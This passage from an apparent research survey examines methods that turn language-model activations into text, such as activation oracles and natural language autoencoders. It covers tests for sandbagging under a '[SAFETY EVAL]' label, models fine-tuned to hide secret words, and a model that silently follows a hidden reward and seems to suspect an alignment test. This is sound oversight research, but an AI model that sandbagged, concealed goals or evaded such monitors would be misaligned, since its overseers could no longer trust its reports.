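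Their other example has better support. Llama often gives 9.11 as larger than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder about the target's non-numerical concepts, its answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues (2024) had already corrected such errors by suppressing date-related neurons. That intervention connects the concept to the mistake, which agreement between the decoder and encoder could not do alone.

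The concepts are not clearly better than those of an ordinary SAE. Their interpretability levelled off after about 100 million training tokens, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. Even a well-labelled list doesn't show which entries led to a particular answer. Researchers could test whether a concept affected the answer by deleting it from the list and asking the question again.

### Explainers trained on the results of experiments

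Other researchers use mechanistic methods to produce an explainer's training data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first version November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers on three tasks. The first was to describe what activates a given SAE feature. The second was to predict whether activation patching would change how the model completes a factual sentence, and what it would say instead. The third was to predict whether removing a hint would change the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

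Li and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can explain it. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. The Qwen explainer predicted the patching outcome exactly in 64.0% of cases and the Llama explainer in 54.1%. For predicting the effect of removing a hint, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. A copy of Qwen without this training scored less than 10% on both tasks. When Llama was the target, the Llama explainer did better than the Qwen explainer.

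Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in a way that other models cannot. But a Qwen explainer trained without the patched activation still predicted 59.9% of the patching outcomes exactly, which is better than the Llama explainer did with the activation. Much of Qwen's advantage on this task must therefore come from something other than reading the activation, probably from being able to predict how a model like itself tends to complete such sentences. The hint task doesn't involve reading an activation.

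The feature descriptions are better evidence that the explainers use the vectors they receive, but they don't show that a model has to be explaining itself. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, while the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on them and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's seems to matter more than size. On whole activations, which none of these three models had seen in training, the two Llama models scored about 50 on a different measure and Qwen scored 21.1. A much larger Llama model scored at most 33.8.

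These scores also depend on the quality of the reference labels. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed only about 27 to mistakes by the explainer and more than 40 to poor labels. One label described a feature as responding to technical terms, while the explainer correctly described it as responding to phrases of contrast, such as "rather than". Patching results don't have this problem, because they show what the target did.

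An explainer of this kind can make quick predictions when running every experiment would take too long, and researchers can check any of them by running the experiment. Li and colleagues say that researchers must always validate such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

The research organisation Transluce, where several of the researchers behind both hybrids work, plans to train an explainer on a much wider range of experiments. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a model that would learn from Python programs. Each program changes the target, for example by altering its prompt, steering its activations or fine-tuning it, and then measures the result. The oversight model would first learn to predict some of a program's outputs from the others, then practise on harder tasks with checkable answers, and finally learn to answer questions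 in ordinary language.

Suppose someone asks when a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability. The oversight model would turn the question into a program that runs the same tasks with and without the label "[SAFETY EVAL]". Another model rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports sandbagging if the average falls by more than 1.5 points when the label is present. The oversight model would search for kinds of task that produce this drop, and a person could run the program to confirm its findings.

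This would make every answer testable without relying on the oversight model's account of how it reached the answer. Steinhardt says that the training data "can never be wrong", since running a program shows what it outputs. But the program may not measure what the person asked about. For example, a model might write shorter or more cautious replies after seeing the word "safety", and the judge might rate them as less skilful even though the model was not holding anything back. The proposal also rests on the hypothesis that every well-defined question about a model's behaviour can be written as such a program. When Steinhardt published it in July 2026, Transluce had planned the oversight model and a series of staged tests but had not yet trained the model.

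## Do explainers read the activation, or guess from the text?

An experiment can show that an explainer's answer is right without showing where the answer came from. Suppose a model working on a maths problem is about to change its approach. The text just before that point mentions modular arithmetic, and an oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle could give the same report whether it found a sign of uncertainty in the activations or only recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from them and took "uncertain" from the question it was asked.

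The example comes from *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), which points out that text inversion, the recovery of nearby text, can mislead users of any method that reads activations. This is a particular worry with oracles, because most of their training consists of predicting neighbouring words. An oracle can combine the recovered text with general knowledge from the language model it was built on, and so give many correct answers that a researcher could have got by reading the transcript. This would fail in the cases that matter most for safety. If a model writes something innocent while pursuing a hidden goal, an explainer that works from the text will give an innocent explanation too.

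Researchers hope to get privileged information from activations, meaning information that nobody could work out from the input text and general knowledge alone. This definition doesn't specify whose general knowledge counts, which affects how much we can conclude from some of the results below.

### Controls for guessing

A text-only baseline gives a language model the transcript and the question, but no activations. If the baseline scores as well as the explainer, the test did not require activations. The explainer may still have used them, but its score is no evidence that it did. The comparison is only fair if the baseline is as capable as the explainer and has had as much training on that kind of question.

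A matched-token test uses activations from identical tokens in two runs where the target model's internal state should differ. An explainer that only recovers those tokens must give the same answer for both runs. The test rules out more when researchers keep all of the text the same and create the difference by fine-tuning or steering the model, because the text then contains no difference to recover. If they change an earlier part of the prompt, attention heads may carry information about the changed words into the activations at the matched tokens, where the explainer can recover it.

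A third control is to run the explainer without activations, which shows how much it can answer from its own knowledge and the wording of the question.

### Questions that the text already answers

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first appeared September 2025) applied the first of these controls to Patchscopes and to Pan and colleagues' trained reader. Its lead author, Millicent Li, is not the Belinda Li who led the work that found models better at explaining themselves than at explaining each other.

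They used the six sets of factual questions on which Pan and colleagues' reader had easily beaten Patchscopes and linear probes. For the text-only baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original phrase and the question. They also tested text inversion directly. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, then gave the recovered text to the ordinary copy. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

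| Question | Reader with activations | Ordinary copy with the text | Ordinary copy with recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

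The reader scored higher on the two sets about athletes. The scoring may have helped it, because it counted only the first 20 tokens of each reply and ordinary models tend to give longer answers. On Ministral-8B-Instruct, the text-only copy averaged 68% and the reader 61%. Patchscopes, which received a single activation, averaged 38% on Llama and 27% on Ministral.

These results show that the activations preserve enough of the text to answer the questions. The reader could therefore work by recovering the text, though the results don't prove that it does.

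The tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to follow the training of their NLAs have the same limitation. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on every test, so they use the tests to compare NLAs with each other, not to show that NLAs find things other methods miss.

### Facts that only one model has learned

To test the explainer on questions it could not answer from the text, Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The explainer had not seen the biographies, so it could learn a person's favourite food only from the target's activations. In one version, the facts fitted the names, so a name was a clue to the person's country. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In a third, they made up both the names and the facts.

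Pan and colleagues' reader was apparently guessing the country from the names. It was right 72% of the time when the facts fitted the names, 3% of the time when the facts were shuffled, and never in the fully invented version. When it was given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers still matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

The researchers then taught the invented facts to the explainer but not to the target. An explainer that relied on the target's activations should not have been able to give these facts, but this one gave the invented favourite food 45% of the time. It averaged 27% over six kinds of fact, compared with 24% when the target had been taught them too, so teaching the target made no visible difference. Some of the matching answers were probably lucky guesses, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values.

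Karvonen and colleagues got a better result with their more broadly trained oracles. They also shuffled the facts and gave the target model only the words "My name is" and a name. An untrained copy of the model answered about 5% of questions correctly, while the full oracles for open models answered about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%, though for Claude the choice of training data made no clear difference. The facts were neither in the text nor in anything the oracles had learned, so some of the correct answers must have come from the activations.

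The 14% result is hard to judge because nobody knows how much the activations contained. Linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions, so they may not have represented the facts very robustly. A model can also store a fact in its weights without retrieving it every time it processes a name.

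An explainer can also score low when the activations do contain the information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. In one version of the experiment, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. Training on activations that always carried the word had apparently taught these oracles to leave it out, so an oracle's failure to mention something doesn't show that the activations lack it.

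### Oracles on safety-relevant tasks

Jakkli and colleagues tested the released oracles for Qwen3 on reasoning transcripts and other material closer to what a safety researcher might examine. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* is the conference version of this work. A judge model rated 49.4% of the answers on one varied set of problems as vague or generic. More specific answers often got the topic right and the details wrong. When the target model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle said the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". That is a common textbook exercise on the same topic, so the oracle may have recognised the topic and filled in the details from memory.

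The researchers then ran a matched-token test. One prompt described a swimming pool as 25 metres long and 10 metres wide. The other gave only its floor area, 250 square metres, and the target's response was visibly confused. The researchers took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from responses to complete prompts like the first, and inserted the same tokens into responses to the incomplete ones. They then asked the oracle whether the target was missing any information.

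The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 pairs. It reported missing information in 59% of cases where nothing was missing and 57% of cases where something was, and it never correctly identified what was missing. This is strong evidence that its answers did not depend on the target's confusion, but weaker evidence that the oracle could not have detected confusion, because activations on such bland words may contain little trace of it. A probe trained on the same fragments could check whether they do.

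The sycophancy test used moral dilemmas where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen's answer from A to B. With the hint, its chain of thought gave reasons for B without mentioning the user. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle ranked a sycophantic response above an ordinary one 60% of the time (an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). A probe reached 0.77, but this score is probably inflated because the probe was tested on its own training examples. Both figures are imprecise because the test used only ten prompts of each kind.

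Bauer and colleagues blame such poor results on the oracles' tendency to answer "No". That tendency explains low accuracy better than it explains a low AUC, which depends only on how the responses rank. Their own AUC was higher, at 0.83, but it came from different transcripts, whose text may have contained more clues.

In another test, the target had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out its working. When asked what number the target was about to give, the oracle mentioned 10 or 12 whether the correct answer was −8,369 or 138. The target may not have worked out the harder sums by that point, but the oracle mentioned the same numbers even for 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues add that the right number could still have ranked high among the oracle's possible replies.

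### Why a model changes its mind

Results were more mixed when the researchers asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. They collected 2,300 such moments where the reason was not obvious from the preceding text. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason for about 10% of them. The researchers then discarded every case that a language model could also answer from the preceding text, which left about 5% of the 2,300, or roughly 100.

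The oracle could have been reading the activations in those cases, so the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to see whether the oracle's answers would change to match. In one example, the model had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391. The researchers changed the reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle received the same. The oracle's answers changed from algebraic identities to digits. But "units digit" appeared in the text just before those tokens, so the oracle could have recovered the phrase from there.

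The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of 15 edited cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before the matched tokens. It gave the same answer as before in five cases and a wrong new one in two. The oracle therefore used information beyond the matched tokens, but that information apparently came from earlier text.

These tests may have given the oracle too few activations. Bauer and colleagues supplied more in their own version of the tests. With activations from 20 tokens, the original oracle roughly matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it did better.

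The comparison was unequal because the oracle had been trained to answer questions about a model's state and the Qwen baseline had not. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues tried to correct for this by training a text-only model on the same objective, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this in a footnote and are too unsure of it to present it as strong evidence. If the result held up across tasks, an oracle would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains some information, but it would be no better at monitoring a model than a text-only model trained to read the transcript.

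### Better without activations

Qwen models have learned about events that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but they often deny the events or evade questions about them. Jakkli and colleagues hoped that an oracle could reveal the information the model withheld. They asked the oracle three questions on each of three topics. It detected censorship in five of the nine cases when given activations and in seven without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that was given the conversation also detected censorship in five.

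Nine answers are too few to show that the activations made the oracle worse, but they give no sign that the activations helped. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and already has the censored facts in its weights. Its training on other questions seems to have weakened its tendency to avoid those facts. Someone who saw only its answers might have thought it was extracting the facts from the target.

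### Signals that the text cannot explain

The same study also found signs that the oracle reads the activation. In a multiple-choice version of the question about changing course, the oracle scored 66% and a language model given the same few tokens of text scored 47%. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is about three questions. The oracle was also much better at recovering previous tokens, scoring 0.45 against 0.20, but this skill is also what makes text inversion possible.

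The steering test is more convincing. The researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the target's activations while it answered a question about its day. Its reply was nearly identical to the normal one, and a language model given the reply detected nothing unusual. But the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The target began to talk like a pirate only when the researchers steered more strongly.

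Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found similar evidence for NLAs. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, each copy to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then gave all three copies the same prompts, none of which contained the words, and read the activations with an NLA trained on the original model. On the shared text, the descriptions named a copy's own word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion cannot explain this difference, because the text was the same for all three copies. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that ordinary oracles could often name the secret word when the target was writing controlled, uninformative text.

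All of these signals were planted, and they were probably easier to read than most natural ones. Steering shifts every activation in the same direction. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning a model to keep one secret may work similarly, by adding a constant bias to its activations. A passing doubt about one step in a calculation may produce a much weaker signal. The evidence that explainers can read activations is therefore good for persistent, planted signals but much weaker for the brief states that safety researchers most want to see.

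### What Qwen could not tell from the text

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested whether an NLA could reveal knowledge that nobody had planted in the model. Information about a writer's age or native language should help a model predict text, but its developers may never have trained it to report that information. The researchers use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a model represents but can't or won't state.

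The researchers used 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups, 996 passages of prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by people with nine different native languages. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the age group, period or native language. They then chose random positions in each document (eight for age, four for period and five for native language), and an NLA for Qwen3-8B wrote eight descriptions at each position.

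Qwen3-8B, the target model, had to guess the attribute from either the document or the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations. The researchers tried 32 wordings of the question, in case one happened to suit the text badly. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. In most of the earlier tests, by contrast, a model reading the text had done about as well as the explainer.

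However, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 identified essay writers' native languages much more accurately from the text alone. A good enough reader could therefore get the information from the essay, and it was privileged only relative to what Qwen could report when asked.

That doesn't make the NLA's descriptions guesses. Opus's answer shows what can be inferred from the text, which may be more than Qwen inferred. The descriptions are still evidence of what Qwen represents, unless the NLA made the inference itself. It may have, because during its warm start it learned to imitate summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Qwen. It could have learned from them to infer a writer's background from traces of phrasing in the activations, even if Qwen never inferred it.

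One check would be to train another copy of Qwen on the same summaries but give it the text instead of activations. If its descriptions were just as helpful, the improvement would come from the training and not from extra information in the activations. The copy should also write as many descriptions as the NLA did, because combining many noisy descriptions could raise Qwen's accuracy. In the age test, Qwen received 64 descriptions of each blog post.

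An NLA could be more useful for the most advanced models, because there may be no stronger model to read the text instead. But this test can't show that, because models like Opus can already report these attributes from the text. Bazzani and Mossing suggest building new tests around attributes that the more capable model represents but cannot reliably report.

### What a convincing test needs

The test question should be about the model and have an answer that the text doesn't reveal. Li and colleagues suggest using cases where the target and the explainer would answer differently when given the same input. If the explainer's answer changes to match the target's when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. A probe tested on new examples can help confirm that the activations contain the information. Without this check, a failure may only show that the researchers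 chose activations that lack it.

The text-only baseline should include both the strongest model available and a copy of the explainer's base model given equivalent training on text. Comparing the explainer with the first shows whether an auditor needs activations at all, and comparing it with the second shows whether activations give the explainer anything beyond its training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends also running every evaluation without activations. For the matched-token test, it is best to keep the entire text the same and vary the model, as Torrielli and colleagues did, and to count how often the explainer reports a different model's secret.

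Supplying more activations makes it easier for the explainer to copy the text. When Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on 12 consecutive activations instead of one, the longest passages it repeated from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, up from 2.8.

The hardest part of testing this is finding natural states where the right answer is known. Fine-tuning provides known answers but may make the signal unusually easy to read. Editing the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes also provides a known answer, without changing the model.

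## Does a good reconstruction show that a description is true?

Suppose an NLA has only two activations to describe: (1, 0), from a text about dogs, and (0, 1), from a text about baking. The verbaliser writes "baking" for the first and "dogs" for the second. The reconstructor, which trained alongside it, has learned to turn "baking" into (1, 0) and "dogs" into (0, 1). Both reconstructions are exact, so the FVE is 1, but both descriptions are false. If the verbaliser switched to the correct words, the same reconstructor would return (0, 1) for the dog text and (1, 0) for the baking text, each with a squared error of 2. Always predicting the mean gives a squared error of 0.5, so the FVE would fall to 1 − 2/0.5 = −3.

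Real NLAs are unlikely to swap whole subjects like this. The warm start trains both halves to use words in roughly the ordinary way, and the penalty for drifting from it discourages them from giving words new meanings. The reconstructor is also a language model, so a description that mentions dogs tends to produce activations in it similar to those a text about dogs produces in a model. A high FVE is therefore some evidence that a description has the right general subject. It is much weaker evidence that the description's other details are right, such as names, quotations and claims about the model's intentions.

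### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstruction score measures how well a description picks out an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. They imagine an NLA writing that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

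They call the first part of such a description the identifying clause and the second the characterising clause. A witness's description can likewise identify a suspect in a police line-up without establishing what the suspect did. They also borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A reader who believes a characterising clause because the reconstruction was good fails this test whenever a false clause would have scored just as well.

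This argument shows that false claims can score well, but not how often they do. Šekrst and Geld accept that characterising clauses sometimes affect the score, but the score then depends on where the words move the vector, not on whether the claim is true.

A small distance between two vectors doesn't guarantee that the model would treat them alike, either. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained small modules to edit a model's activations so that it would respond as if someone had added a suggestion to its prompt or removed one. Some modules were trained to match the activations that the changed prompt would produce, and others to match the output probabilities. The modules trained on activations came closer to the target activations but changed the output less effectively. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, they closed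 20.4% of the gap in output probabilities, compared with 47.8% for the modules trained on output probabilities. On a Gemma model, they could widen the gap. This evidence is indirect because the modules edited activations rather than reconstructing them as NLAs do, but NLAs are trained on a similar measure of distance.

### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the descriptions into checkable claims and compared each with the text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, such as the claim that a passage is about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. It supported only 28% of claims that named people, works or other entities, and 24% of claims about specific details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean records, for example, the description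 named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention.

NLAs for smaller, open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four that Anthropic had released in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims either had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a model given only the descriptions could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

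One example shows that a description can be both wrong and informative. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they indicate that the text is revealing someone's real name, and the last two surnames resemble "Grizzell". A reconstructor can use that information, even though the names would mislead a reader who trusted them.

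Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, an index combining unsupported claims with writing faults rose as FVE rose (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). A rising FVE is therefore no sign that the claims are becoming more accurate. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, however, because any two quantities that increase during training will be correlated.

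Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results were too noisy to be much use for judging individual claims. Šekrst and Geld add that one would expect the same order if the reconstructor responded to how closely a claim relates to the text and not to whether it is true, because true claims are usually the most closely related.

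The experiment with deliberately false starting summaries gives clearer evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require accurate descriptions. The resulting NLA had an FVE only 0.02 below the ordinary NLA's. But Denamganaï notes in a review of the experiment that a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible as statements about the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. Reinforcement learning had raised the share of plausible claims from 0.08% to 0.7% for the NLA that started from false summaries, but lowered it from 21% to 7.6% for the ordinary one.

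A side experiment supports the idea that a few correct details, such as the last word of the text, account for most of the reconstruction quality. When the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which concerns the last token, the resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the ordinary NLA's 0.70. All of these results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose ordinary NLA was already wrong most of the time. An NLA as accurate as the one for Opus 4.6 might lose more by starting from false summaries.

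### One false claim

Denamganaï tested directly whether reconstruction can distinguish a true description from a nearly identical false one, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reconstructor served as the judge. It turned each candidate description *c* into a vector, and the score measured how closely that vector's direction matched the activation *h*:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The test favours the NLA because the judge has the activation to compare against and a human reader does not.

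For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï first compared the NLA's description with descriptions of eight other conversations. The matching description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model rewrite each description to make one claim false while leaving 96–98% of the text unchanged. One rewrite changed only "trademark" to "copyright" in a statement about what the user needed help with. Against these altered versions, the original won 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%.

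The angles between the vectors help to explain this. The reconstruction of an original description was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so it ended up hardly any further from the activation. Making one claim false increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

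The reconstructions may still carry a weak signal of truth. When Denamganaï replaced single words mechanically, without trying to make a claim false, the original description won 48–51% of the time, slightly less often than against the false rivals. A trained classifier might also extract more from the reconstructions than the cosine does. One that Denamganaï tried scored 0.903 at distinguishing original descriptions from superficially altered ones, against 0.533 for the cosine, but Denamganaï has not yet applied it to the one-claim rivals.

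The experiment also assumes that the NLA's original description is true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model lacked support or were contradicted. If the user had asked about neither trademarks nor copyright, the judge would have had no reason to prefer the original. The 60.2% may therefore underestimate how well reconstruction distinguishes true claims from false ones. Repeating the test with only claims that the conversation confirms would give a clearer answer.

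### Steering with an edited description

Interventions can test a description in a way that reconstruction cannot, and an NLA makes them easy to construct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a description, pass both versions through the reconstructor and take the difference:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then steer the target model by adding Δ to its activations. In their first test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. However, the method worked only about half the time.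 The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have made that word more likely.

The second test avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward, and also suggested that the model suspected an alignment test.

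The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at the end of the formula. They averaged Δ over five descriptions and added the result to the activation at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. All of its answers were still numbers, so the steering had not just disrupted the model. Since the edit contained no number for the model to repeat, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation and that this belief influenced its choice.

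Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. Δ carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state at that token affects the choice of number, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, because steering could have the same effect in all three cases.

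The experiment may also test the reconstructor more than the verbaliser. A researcher could write "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalised" by hand, pass both sentences through the reconstructor and steer with the difference, without reading the model's activation. If this worked equally well, the steering result would add little support for the NLA's original description. Comparing against a random vector can't rule this out, because almost any direction related to rewards should affect the behaviour more than a random one. A better control would be to edit a claim known to be false in the description and see whether steering with that edit also changes the model's behaviour.

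The effect is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt, including to the size of the reward, can change how often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public interface.

### Checking claims after training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims in the final description had appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

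This check works when the NLA's made-up details change from token to token. It would miss the swap between dogs and baking, which would recur throughout a text. It would also miss a pattern learned in the warm start, such as the sentence about destroying Carthage that one NLA added to its descriptions until further training removed it. Neighbouring activations also share much of their information, so ten repetitions of a detail are weaker evidence than ten independent observations would be.

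Another option is to read the activation with a tool that was not trained with the verbaliser. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) asks whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, and treats a newly fitted linear probe as an alternative to the reconstructor for reading activations. A probe trained on labelled texts would reveal the swap between dogs and baking. But someone has to choose the property to probe for and collect the labels, which NLAs are meant to make unnecessary.

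Šekrst and Geld suggest putting the identifying and characterising parts of a description in separate fields, and marking the characterising part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. Researchers could automate part of this by editing a characterising clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. This would filter out claims that don't affect the reconstruction, but a claim that passed would be open to the same doubts as the reward edit.

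### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task itself, because the usual score can't reward some kinds of useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that correctly calls it "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to commit to a single vector, and the two that remain point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the smallest error it can expect is

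2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is (0, 0), so the error is 2, the same as with no description at all. The verbaliser earns nothing for being right.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation and must predict the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" shows which one it came from. The verbaliser's reward sums how accurately the reconstructor removes the noise at many noise levels, so a description can now increase the reward by narrowing the possibilities.

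The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions also had fewer writing faults and were on average about as useful as the ordinary NLAs' for answering questions about the text and predicting the model's response, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward does not check claims against the text and may still favour unsupported wording. The reward would also give a perfect score to the swapped descriptions of dogs and baking, because a reconstructor that has learned the swap can also use it to remove noise. The researchers also ran the models in different ways, which makes it harder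 to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. They trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 steps, then added a second reward for a final 50. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the text before the activation and four continuations that a model had generated from it. It gave each description a score *s* from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims, and the total reward became

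r = −(reconstruction error) + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

The most accurate descriptions gained 0.0213 in reward, and the least accurate lost the same amount. This adjustment accounted for about half of the variation in reward between descriptions. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially. The only clear loss was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

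The accuracy reward can also encourage vagueness. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly because its claims became less specific. For an announcement of a Korean-language event offering Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward described an academic event, likely at a university, "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Limiting the reward to the last 50 steps mostly avoided the problem, though vagueness still rose slightly.

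### More input and more training

Some errors may arise because a single activation doesn't contain enough information. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLA on models trained to conceal a secret word. For six of these models, it revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an early layer, even though they had trained it only on layer 24. So they built a version that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 at once but still reconstructs only layer 24. This version was better at finding secrets and injected concepts represented in early layers, and did about as well or better on their other tests. Reconstructing additional layers brought no clear benefit.

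They then added a weighted average of the layer-24 activations from all earlier positions, with weights learned during training. This helped the NLA identify when a passage of prose was written, but made little difference elsewhere. When they also added the accuracy reward, the NLA beat the original on most of their evaluations.

Longer training did not reliably improve the descriptions. Every evaluation improved in the first 100 steps, but after that some levelled off and others got worse. In one test, Qwen answered maths problems without writing out any working, and a judge checked whether the NLA's description mentioned a plausible method. Scores on this test rose early and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Scores for the historical period of prose passages followed the same pattern. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information contributes little to reconstruction,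 so the verbaliser gradually replaces it with details that contribute more. The secret-word and injected-concept tests kept improving for most of training, so no single stopping point was best for every purpose.

### Claims about the model's own thinking
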